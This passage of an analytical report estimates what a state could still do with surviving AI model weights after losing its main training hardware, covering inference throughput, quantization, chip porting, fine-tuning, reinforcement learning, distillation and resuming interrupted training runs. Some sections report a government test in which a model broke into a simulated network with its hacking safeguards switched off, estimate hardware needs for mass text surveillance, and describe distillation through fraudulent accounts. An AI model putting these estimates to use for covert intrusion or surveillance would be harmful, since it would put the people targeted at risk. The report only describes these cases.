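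Newer hardware does much better on short texts. Epoch AI estimates that a 72-chip rack running Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits with speculative decoding generates about 400,000 tokens per second, or about 44,000 per eight chips, when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The estimate comes from a model calibrated against runs on real hardware. With 128,000 tokens of input, it falls to about 1,200 tokens per second per eight chips, because the chips have far more text to read and compare for each request.

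The table shows these rates scaled up, assuming that every server has enough work and that servers with newer chips approach the efficiency of a 72-chip rack. The second assumption is optimistic for standalone servers.

| Servers of eight accelerators | DeepSeek's rate, 2025 | Newer chips, 8,000-token inputs | Newer chips, 128,000-token inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,600 tokens/s | 44,000 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
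| 100 | 860,000 | 4.4 million | 120,000 |
| 10,000 | 86 million | 440 million | 12 million |

One server with newer chips could support about 1,250 agents on short texts and about 34 on long ones, if each agent writes 35 tokens per second, the minimum speed in Epoch AI's calculation. The last column is probably the best guide to serious use. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX*, a benchmark of inference hardware, that long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial services. In such sessions, more than 95 percent of the input can come from the cache, which saves much of the computation if the server has enough memory to hold the cache. Epoch AI's estimate assumes the model processes every input from the beginning, so a well-run server should exceed 1,200 tokens per second.

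The number of model instances a state can run depends heavily on the age of its surviving chips. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at a set speed. NVIDIA reports that on this test its GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 systems. That is a manufacturer's best case, but independent estimates also show inference capacity growing faster than raw computing capacity. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity. His *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* explains that inference performance depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on FLOP per second. A state that lost its newest racks and kept its older servers would therefore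 lose a larger share of its instances than of its FLOP per second.

### What lower precision costs

Rounding the weights from 8 bits to 4 makes them smaller and faster to read, but adds small errors to every parameter. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* (Kurtic, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They showed no measurable loss of accuracy from an 8-bit floating-point format and a loss of 1 to 3 percent from 8-bit integers. Models with 4-bit weights did about as well as those with 8-bit integers.

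Long inputs are harder for quantized models. In *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) found an average performance loss of about 0.8 percent at 8 bits, but up to 59 percent on some long-input tasks at 4 bits. The losses varied widely between models and rounding methods, so an owner can't assume that a 4-bit version that does well on short questions will also work as an agent. Both groups tested models well below today's frontier.

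A developer can avoid most of the loss by including the rounding in the later stages of training, so that the model learns to tolerate it. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and reported all its benchmark scores at 4 bits. This training is easier to do before a cluster is lost. An owner with only a 16-bit copy can still round it on a single large server, but should use 8 bits if the memory allows, or test the 4-bit version on long tasks before relying on it.

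### Moving to another kind of chip

Nothing in a weights file ties it to one manufacturer's chips. The difficulty is in the software that runs the model, because every operation, such as attention or the routing of tokens to experts, needs a small program, or kernel, written or compiled for the particular chip. Nvidia's chips use a system called CUDA, Google's TPUs use XLA, Amazon's Trainium chips use Neuron, and Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN. Each comes with kernels for common operations, but an unusual design such as Kimi K3's needs new ones.

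Engineers must also decide how to divide the model among chips with different amounts of memory and different links. Eight of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with 128 GB each, hold 1,024 GB. One trillion parameters at 8 bits take up 1,000 GB of that, leaving almost no room for the conversations the model is processing. If a chip can't calculate in the weights' number format, the software must convert them, either in advance or as it reads them.

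Getting a model to run on other hardware usually takes less time than getting it to run fast. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* advises customers that they may need to divide the model differently or use custom kernels to reach the expected speed on another platform. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, found that many techniques for faster inference worked well individually on AMD's chips but were much less competitive with Nvidia's when combined. A state that moves its model in a hurry should expect to run fewer instances on each chip at first.

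With enough work, a model can run on other hardware with little loss of speed or accuracy. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 on Ascend chips after converting it to 8-bit integers. They measured 1,943 output tokens per second per chip, or about 15,500 for eight, and reported accuracy comparable to DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 for eight H800 chips doing the same part of the work. Huawei's engineers did the tuning on a system they had designed, so an outside team would probably take longer to match these results.

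A faulty port can also degrade a model without stopping it. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. In August 2025, a wrong setting on some of its TPU servers caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic had many users to report such faults and could compare results across platforms. It is also well prepared to lose one kind of chip, because it has already written and tested the software for the other two. A laboratory that has used only one kind would have to start this work after the attack.

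### One instance and ten thousand

If the port is correct and the precision is the same, an instance on a lone server is as capable as one in the largest data center. It has the same knowledge and solves the same problems when given the same number of tokens to reason with. But many of the most impressive results come from using more compute to let a model reason for longer, try repeatedly, or work in a large team. Two results from late 2026 show how widely the requirements differ.

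The first is a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It has no deliberately planted way in, and the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the network's design went through a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) counts 12 successful runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

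The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than intended. A state that owns the weights can also remove the safeguards. Defenders would make a real attack harder and probably more expensive, but even at a hundred times the cost, an attack would need little hardware. If GPT-6.2 Astra is about the size of Kimi K2.6, one server with newer chips could run about 34 attempts at once. If it is larger, the number could be several times lower.

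The other result is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once to find the proof, finishing about 88 hours after the first ones started. They used about 130 billion output tokens. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes proof would cost $6.5 million, nearly 39,000 times the cost of the median break-in.

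With a tenth of the agents, the same work would take 880 hours, or about 37 days, if it divides evenly. With 100 agents it would take about a year. Several details of the effort suggest that it wouldn't divide evenly:

- OpenAI moved agents onto the problem along the way, so fewer than 10,000 may have been working at the start. The total would then be less than 880,000 agent-hours, and a smaller team would finish sooner than the simple calculation suggests.
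- Different groups tried different approaches, and OpenAI passed the best ideas between them. A smaller team would have to try some of these approaches one after another, and might abandon the right one.
- Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about the Euler equations, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. This step took about 5,000 agent-hours, which even a small team could manage in days.
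- OpenAI switched the agents to a better version of the model when further training produced one. A state that had just lost its training cluster would have to continue with the version it had.

Ten thousand agents also need fewer than ten thousand servers. Over 88 hours, 130 billion tokens is about 410,000 per second. At the rates in the table for newer chips, a model like Kimi K2.6 could produce that on about 10 servers with short inputs or about 350 with long ones. OpenAI's internal model may well be larger. If each token put ten times the load on the servers, the range would rise to 100 to 3,500 servers. The upper figure is equivalent to 28,000 accelerators, well below the 80,000 in the table's last row. A state that lost its main training site might therefore still be able to mount an effort of this size, although it would have to take the servers from other users.

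### Which uses need many instances

Some uses need few instances because they involve a limited number of targets or questions, and each answer is valuable. Examples include breaking into a chosen network and finding flaws in widely used software. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model with openly released weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Planning a military operation, analyzing captured documents and working on a weapon design probably need few instances too. A few hundred would be a large number for any of these tasks.

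Mass surveillance of text needs little hardware because a model can read much faster than it can write. If a government wanted a model to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 50 million people and write only a brief note on the few that matter, the model would have to read 500 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI's figures imply that a 72-chip rack can read about 5 million tokens per second, so the job would take slightly more than one rack.

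Defending networks takes more computing than attacking them, because a defender has to watch every network all the time, while an attacker can choose one target and wait. Giving each of 100,000 organizations one agent on permanent watch would take about 2,900 servers at the long-input rate. Some defensive work takes less computing, since a flaw found once can be fixed everywhere. Still, a state that lost most of its accelerators would probably keep more of its ability to attack than of its ability to defend.

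Most economic uses need many instances because the value comes from the number of people served. Epoch AI estimates from reports about Meta that an employee there uses about 1 million output tokens a day. Running around the clock, 100 servers could serve 10,000 such workers at the long-input rate or 74,000 at DeepSeek's rate, enough for a government's most important agencies. Ten thousand servers could serve 1 million to 7.4 million, compared with about 30 million software engineers worldwide. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models. Losing the hardware would immediately disrupt an economy that depended on that many agents, even if every weights file survived.

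AI research may be the most demanding use of a surviving model. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Running these agents also takes up accelerators needed for the experiments they are meant to run.

Owners who are short of hardware can get more work done by giving routine tasks to a cheaper model. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token hacking test on an earlier simulated network cost the AI Security Institute about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a loose measure of hardware use, but a 70-fold range suggests that owners could run many more copies if they accepted a weaker model.

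Deadlines matter as much as volume. If the work can wait, a state with a tenth of its instances mainly loses time. A mathematical proof is nearly as useful after 37 days as after four, but a warning of an attack may be useless after an hour.

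## Fine-tuning and distilling a surviving model

Improving a finished model takes far less hardware than training one from scratch, and the lightest methods run on a single server. Building a new, larger model still takes a large cluster, even if it can learn from a good existing one.

### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the gradients and running averages of ordinary training by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. For each matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then computes with

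W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W with 6,144 rows and 6,144 columns holds 37.7 million parameters. At a rank of 32, the adapter matrices B (6,144 rows by 32 columns) and A (32 rows by 6,144 columns) together hold about 393,000, roughly 1 percent as many as W. B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior at first. After training, the owner can add the product BA to W or keep the adapter as a small separate file.

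At the same ratio, an adapter for the one-trillion-parameter model would have 10 billion parameters and need about 0.16 TB with its gradients and optimizer state. The frozen weights take 0.5 TB at 4 bits, so both fit in the 1.5 TB of memory on a server with eight 192 GB accelerators. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that computation also falls by about a third, because the frozen weights need no gradients. Training Kimi K2.6 on 100 million tokens would take such a server about 40 minutes if the chips reached 30 percent of their top 16-bit speed.

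Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared adapters with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. Adapters learned equally well on datasets of the usual size for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning they matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest size, probably because this training provides so little information to store. If each attempt at a problem yields about one bit (right or wrong), one of the company's math runs supplied 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes an adapter design that can shrink further, to a single trained number.

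Adapters also work on the largest open models. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes 12 hours of reinforcement learning on Kimi K3 with 64 Nvidia GB300 chips. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13 to 23 out of 30 and was still rising when the run ended. Answers longer than 4,096 tokens counted as wrong, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to write shorter answers. According to xyzlabs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, a program called Orbit can do this kind of training for one-trillion-parameter models on a single server with eight B200 chips.

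Fine-tuning is hard to get right, though. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes adapter training of a 744-billion-parameter model on two such servers. At first the frozen weights didn't fit in memory. Then the software loaded the same group of experts onto every chip without reporting an error. Finally, the model's scores collapsed. The engineers tried the standard remedies without success, then fixed the problem by removing one term from the training formula. A state that still has its staff would have people who can find such faults.

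Adapters are limited mainly by their capacity. Thinking Machines found that they learn less efficiently than full fine-tuning once a dataset holds more information than they can store. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures, so models with equal scores may still differ. An adapter is a good way to teach a model a new tool, a style or a narrow skill, but a poor way to give it a large new body of knowledge.

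### Full fine-tuning

Changing every parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, the 14 in a full checkpoint plus 2 for the gradient. One trillion parameters therefore need 16 TB, or at least 11 servers of eight 192 GB accelerators. Activations, the intermediate results kept to compute gradients, need additional memory and can be large. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) found that a simple version of one function in Kimi K3 would use more than 100 GB per chip when each chip handled about 100,000 tokens. Rewriting the function saved about 90 GB.

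An owner who is short of accelerators can move much of the rest to the servers' ordinary memory. Feng and Bertoncini, of the training company Applied Compute, kept only the 16-bit weights on the chips. They held the high-precision copy and the averages in host memory, stored the averages at 16 bits, and transferred the gradients in pieces to avoid needing room for all of them at once. Together with the rewritten function, these changes reduced the number of GPUs needed for each copy of the model in training by about 40 percent. A full checkpoint took up 28 TB, or 10 bytes per parameter.

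They tested the system by training Kimi K3 as a coding agent on one long task. In 50 steps, which took less than a day, it matched the score that a model with about 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. They don't publish the score or the number of chips, and their company sells this service, so the test mainly shows that the method works at this size. If larger models learn new tasks faster, as they suggest, a state gains more from fine-tuning its best surviving model than from fine-tuning a smaller, cheaper one.

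### Reinforcement learning on scattered hardware

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its first well-known reasoning model, describes a simple form of reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
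4. A training step makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of the others less likely.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Writing the answers is inference, and it usually takes up most of the hardware. Generating a token takes fewer operations than learning from it, but chips generate text inefficiently. Many runs also discard questions whose answers all got the same reward. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* says that inference is usually the bottleneck and that some attempts at long coding tasks take hours. The company trained the roughly 750-billion-parameter GLM-5 on software tasks using 28 servers with eight H200s each. Each step used 256 attempts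 of up to 131,000 tokens and took less than five minutes.

As with other inference, an owner can spread this part of the work over distant machines. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way. Volunteers around the world generated answers on whatever chips they had, and a central cluster did the training. Sending out each new version of the weights, a 62 GB file, took 14 minutes on average, so the volunteers' machines always worked with weights at least two steps old. In an earlier test on a small model, delays of up to four steps had done no harm. Inference took about 4.5 times as much computation as training.

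QwQ-32B improved only slightly on AIME 2024, from 76.6 to 78.8. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5, probably because the run trained it only on math and code. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gain to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. It was also less stable in training than another model built on the same pretrained base, and they suspect that each round of reinforcement learning makes the next one harder. This is a reason for owners to back up the base model and some intermediate checkpoints along with the finished model.

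A one-trillion-parameter model is harder to distribute across sites, because each site needs at least one large server. At the 590 megabits per second that the volunteers' network averaged, sending 1 TB of new weights would take 3.8 hours. A leased 10-gigabit line would cut that to 13 minutes. With the adapter described earlier, only about 20 GB would have to be sent, which would take under five minutes even on the volunteers' network. The training servers still need to be in one place, but training an adapter may take only one server, and full fine-tuning a few dozen. An attacker who has destroyed the largest sites would have trouble finding a group that small.

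### What reinforcement learning costs

DeepSeek's figures from 2025 are still the best known. Reinforcement learning alone raised its base model's AIME 2024 score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, using 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. *DeepSeek-R1* lists a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour, including the steps that turned the result into R1. The total leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which took about 2.8 million chip-hours. A hundred servers of the same type would finish the R1 work in eight days.

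Fine-tuning a small model costs very little. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a run that substantially improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning for about $9. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists another run, DeepScaleR, that cost about $4,500.

The leading laboratories don't publish how much computation they use for reinforcement learning in 2026, and R1 is no guide to it. Research on small models suggests that it is a substantial share of training computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best split of a fixed amount of computation gave reinforcement learning about 20 percent for a model with 50 million parameters and 28 percent for one with 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) also gives pretraining the largest share, but in its simplified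 model the share for reinforcement learning first rises with total computation and then falls. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more computation for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

The time a given share would take can be estimated from MAI-Thinking-1, a Microsoft model with one trillion parameters, about 35 billion of them active. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports about 33.6 trillion tokens of training before reinforcement learning, which comes to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If reinforcement learning took a quarter of the total budget, it would add 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. At 10 percent, 100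 servers with current chips would need about five months for the reinforcement learning. So a state with 100 servers left could repeat what DeepSeek did in early 2025 within days, but a post-training run of 2026 size would take much of a year, allowing for failed attempts.

Further gains may also require increasing amounts of computation. By one estimate, reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the improvement from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that such estimates rest on limited data and that the methods have probably become much more efficient.

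### How distillation works

In the basic method of distillation, the owner collects questions, has the original model, or teacher, answer them (often discarding the wrong answers), and trains a student model to predict those answers token by token, as it would any other text. An owner who has the teacher's weights can do better by recording the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, so that the student also learns when two words were about equally likely.

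The hardware needed for distillation depends mostly on the student's size. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to fine-tune six open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter student needs about half a terabyte of memory, so it fits on one server. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student trained on them three times, eight H800s running at 30 percent of their peak speed would finish in about 11 days.

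Jaghouar and colleagues tested one of these students, its teacher, and QwQ-32B, which started from the same pretrained model as the student but had extensive reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1, the teacher (671 billion) | Distilled student (32 billion) | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.6 | 69.9 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.1 | 58.4 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.1 | 55.1 | 66.1 |
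| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.6 | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.7 | 72.0 | 83.4 |

The student has 21 times fewer parameters than R1 but scored 86 to 91 percent as high on each test, an excellent result from 800,000 samples. QwQ-32B did better than the student on every test, however, so the base model was capable of more than this distillation achieved.

One weakness of the basic method is that the student practices only on the teacher's text. In use, it has to continue from its own, including its mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades every token. The teacher reads the student's answer and computes the probability it would have given to each possible token at each position. Training then reduces the gap between the two models:

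gap at one position = sum over all tokens of s × log(s / t)

Here s is the student's probability for a token and t is the teacher's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent while the teacher gives them 10 and 90. The gap is 0.75, and it falls to zero when the two agree. The student gets a correction at every token, instead of a single reward at the end as in reinforcement learning. The teacher also uses fairly little compute, because it only processes existing text and doesn't generate any.

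DeepSeek has used this method with several teachers at once, each an expert in one area. According to VESSL AI, DeepSeek used more than ten very large teachers. Their weights sat in shared storage, and the software sorted the samples so that it loaded each teacher only once per batch. An owner can therefore combine many specialists without enough accelerators to run them all at the same time.

### Distilling someone else's model

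Rivals can distill a model without its weights if they can buy its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges targeted coding, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek's accounts also asked Claude to grade answers, which could supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, and to write out the reasoning behind finished responses. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

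Lichtenberg (2026) reported the accusation in *Fortune* and placed it in a long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic could count the exchanges, but it couldn't measure how much the rivals' models gained from them. It also had a stake in the conclusion, since it used the episode to argue for the chip export limits it already supported.

The episode shows that a state that has lost both its cluster and its weights can still learn from a foreign model for as long as it has access. If the weights survive, the state can collect the same kind of data much more easily from its own model, including the full reasoning and all the token probabilities, and no provider can cut it off. At DeepSeek's 2025 rate, 100 servers could generate 16 million answers of 5,000 tokens each in about 26 hours.

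### Can a surviving model train its successor?

Fine-tuning a surviving model can produce its successor if the successor is an improved version of the same model. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. These models were among the most capable of their time. A state that kept its base model, training environments and staff could try to do the same, although OpenAI had a great many accelerators for this work.

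Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can improve a surviving model. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that it only selects among things the model can already do. Epoch AI thinks it also makes some tasks possible that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference. Either way, the starting model matters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, larger models became the best choice each time the compute budget grew, so a state that keeps training the same base model will eventually gain less from its computation than it would with a larger one.

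Student models have outperformed their teachers under certain conditions. In 2023, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on the answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model typically performed between the levels of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher but well short of GPT-4's normal level. The extra ability came from GPT-4's pretraining. A student that learns from specialists in different fields can also become broader than any of them. And a model can improve by training on its own past answers when an outside filter, such as a proof checker or software tests, picks out the good ones. Without such a filter, repeated self-training degrades a model. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained on the raw output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer content of the original data.

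A new base model is much harder to produce. The surviving model can generate much of its training text, as other models did for about 10 trillion of the K2 Team's tokens. Generating that much would take 100 servers between 26 and 135 days at the rates for short texts. But the new model still has to be trained on the text, and training on a token takes the same amount of computation whether a person or a model wrote it.

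Distillation reduces the computation needed to train a new model, but only up to a point. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that when a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary pretraining until the computation reaches a certain level, which rises with the student's size. If the teacher must first be trained for a single student, ordinary pretraining is better. A state with surviving weights already has a teacher, so it could replace its smaller models with less computation. The advantage would be greatest on small compute budgets and may disappear at the budgets that frontier models require.

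Microsoft AI avoided distilling other companies' models because it held that abilities copied this way are acquired faster but are less robust and harder to steer in long reinforcement learning. It pretrained its model from scratch on about 8,000 GB200 chips, using 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Repeating that computation on 100 surviving servers with a total of 800 current chips would take about five months at 30 percent of peak speed, if a fast network connected them. A run with 100 times as much computation would take 41 years on the same servers.

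## Resuming an interrupted training run

An owner who loses a cluster partway through a run can load the last surviving checkpoint on other machines and continue. Restarting adds little computation, even if only the weights survive. A shortage of accelerators is a much bigger problem, because the rest of the run requires the same amount of computation wherever it takes place.

### Restarting from the full state or from weights alone

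Each training step depends only on the current weights, the optimizer's averages, the learning rate and the next batch of text. The full training state determines all four, so a run that loads it takes the same next step it would have taken without the interruption. On different machines the results diverge slightly because the chips add numbers in a different order and round differently, but this makes the resumed run neither better nor worse.

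If only the weights survive, Adam's running averages of the gradient (m) and the squared gradient (v) restart at zero, and its first updates are too large. Midway through a run, a parameter's gradients often change sign between steps, so they partly cancel in m. If the gradients were pure noise, a typical update would be about 0.23 times the learning rate. Right after a reset, both averages reflect a single gradient. Adam scales them up to correct for the short history, so m/√v is 1 or −1 and every parameter moves by the full learning rate. This is one source of the spikes that *LLMTailor* warns about.

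A restart can be worse if the software resets Adam's averages but keeps the old step count. Adam's scaling fades out as the count grows, so it doesn't help in this case. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) analyzes the same problem in parameters that join a network late in training. With factors of 0.9 and 0.999, the first update is 0.1 / √0.001 = 3.16 times the learning rate, and the paper traces sharp spikes in the model's error to such updates. With the K2 Team's factor of 0.95 in place of 0.999, the first update would be 0.45 times the learning rate.

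Engineers avoid the jolt by warming up the learning rate again, starting near zero and raising it while the averages build up again. In a simulation in *SPAM* (2025), m took about 50 steps to recover from one very large gradient and v took more than 200, so a warm-up of several hundred steps is usually enough. *SPAM* proposes resetting the averages on purpose to remove the effects of such large gradients.

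*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) gives the most direct measurement of the penalty. The researchers continued training a 405-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens of new data, once with its old optimizer state and once without. The two runs differed slightly at first but ended with similar errors, and the researchers attributed the remaining difference to chance. They calculated that after 1,000 steps the optimizer's old averages contribute less than 0.0044 percent of the current ones. With a decay factor of 0.95, the contribution falls below that level within 200 steps.

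That model is tiny by current standards. The K2 Team's much larger model also trained well without its old optimizer state, but the team didn't report a parallel run that kept it for comparison. Even if the larger model had learned nothing during the 1,000 steps of its second warm-up, those steps were only 0.2 percent of the run, which would be about five hours in a 90-day run.

The owner also needs to know where the run was in its learning-rate schedule. If the new rate is too high, the model temporarily gets worse, and if it is too low, the model learns slowly from the remaining data. The training logs record the right value, so a laboratory that saved them with the weights doesn't have to guess.

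Engineers can also use logs to identify which data the model has already trained on. Without logs, they would have to reshuffle the whole collection. If the strike came halfway through a single pass over the data, the model would then train on about a quarter of the documents twice and miss another quarter entirely. This does little harm. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on fresh text.

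### Rearranging a checkpoint for other machines

A large run divides its state among thousands of chips according to its parallel layout, and each chip saves its own piece. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process part of the batch. The chips that share one copy may each hold different layers, different parts of each matrix, or different experts. A replacement cluster with a different number of chips needs the state divided differently.

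Suppose eight chips each saved 768 rows of a 6,144-row matrix, and the new layout spreads it over six chips with 1,024 rows each. The second new chip needs rows 1,025 to 2,048, half of which are in the second saved piece and half in the third. The software has to find and join these parts, and do the same for both of Adam's averages and for every other matrix.

*Universal Checkpointing* (2024) describes a system that does this with two formats. During training, each chip quickly writes whatever piece it holds. Before a restart, the software combines the pieces of each parameter into a whole, which it can then divide for any layout and number of machines. One intended use is to continue training on the healthy part of a damaged cluster. ByteDance's system, described by Wan and colleagues, rearranges the pieces while loading them, so it can also restart on a different number of machines. On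 average, it rearranged them 3.88 times as fast as the systems they compared it with.

The new cluster does need enough memory, which for the one-trillion-parameter model means about as many servers as full fine-tuning.

A smaller cluster can keep the same batch size. Each chip processes several portions of the batch in turn and adds up the gradients, and the optimizer updates the weights once the whole batch is done. This gives the same result but takes longer. Moving to a much larger cluster is harder, because each batch may not contain enough text to keep all the chips busy. Engineers can enlarge the batch, but above a critical size this barely improves each update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites research suggesting that the critical size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of training data. DeepSeek used batches of at most 63 million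 tokens to train DeepSeek-V3.

The layout also has to suit the new network. Chips that split a matrix between them exchange results many times per step, so they need very fast links, usually within one server or rack. Mixture-of-experts models add heavy traffic between the chips that hold different experts. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that pretraining a model with about one trillion parameters on shared public machines once seemed unfeasible for these reasons, and describes how flexible open-source software made it practical. A state that has lost its own cluster might therefore be able to use its scientific supercomputers, if they have enough suitable accelerators.

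Numerical precision rarely prevents a run from resuming, because the software can convert the checkpoint's 32-bit weights to other formats. A run can continue at 16 bits on older chips that can't do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, such as Nvidia's A100, though it needs more memory and time. Going from 16 bits to 8 is riskier because the coarser rounding can make training unstable.

Moving a training run to another manufacturer's chips takes more work than moving inference, because training also needs kernels that compute gradients. A faulty kernel gradually damages the weights. A good test is to load an earlier checkpoint, repeat a few hundred steps on the same data, and check that the error follows the curve in the old cluster's logs.

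### Continuing with part of the hardware missing

If only part of a cluster is lost, the run may not need to stop for long. Google trained Gemini 2.5 with data parallelism on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips in multiple data centers. When some chips failed, the software dropped the set of chips containing them, which Google calls a slice, and continued with the rest. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, each such change took tens of seconds, while without this feature the whole run would have waited 10 minutes or more for healthy replacements. Training continued at about 97 percent of its normal speed while a slice was out.

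The chips spent 93.4 percent of the whole run computing. About half of the remaining time went to these changes, and half to rare cases in which they failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) compares this with 97 percent for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run. Newer hardware also makes it easier to work around damage. On Google's early TPUs, a 128-chip job needed 128 idle chips next to each other. An Ironwood system can run four jobs of about 2,000 chips each and still have 16 spare blocks to replace any that fail.

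These figures are for localized failures, but a strike could remove thousands of chips at once, along with their power and network. The principle still applies if every site holds a complete copy of the model. If a run spans four equal sites and loses one, the other three can finish the remaining work in a third more time than all four would have taken.

### How long the remaining work takes

The time needed to finish a run is

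remaining time = remaining FLOP / (accelerators × effective FLOP per second each)

An accelerator's effective speed is its peak speed times the fraction it achieves in practice, often about 30 to 40 percent. Suppose a run has 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP left and each accelerator delivers 10¹⁵ effective FLOP per second, a good rate for a current chip. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators performs 10²⁰ FLOP per second and finishes the run in 2 million seconds, or 23 days. With 10,000 accelerators, it takes 231 days. The last column of the table uses 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per accelerator, about what an Nvidia H100 delivers at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak.

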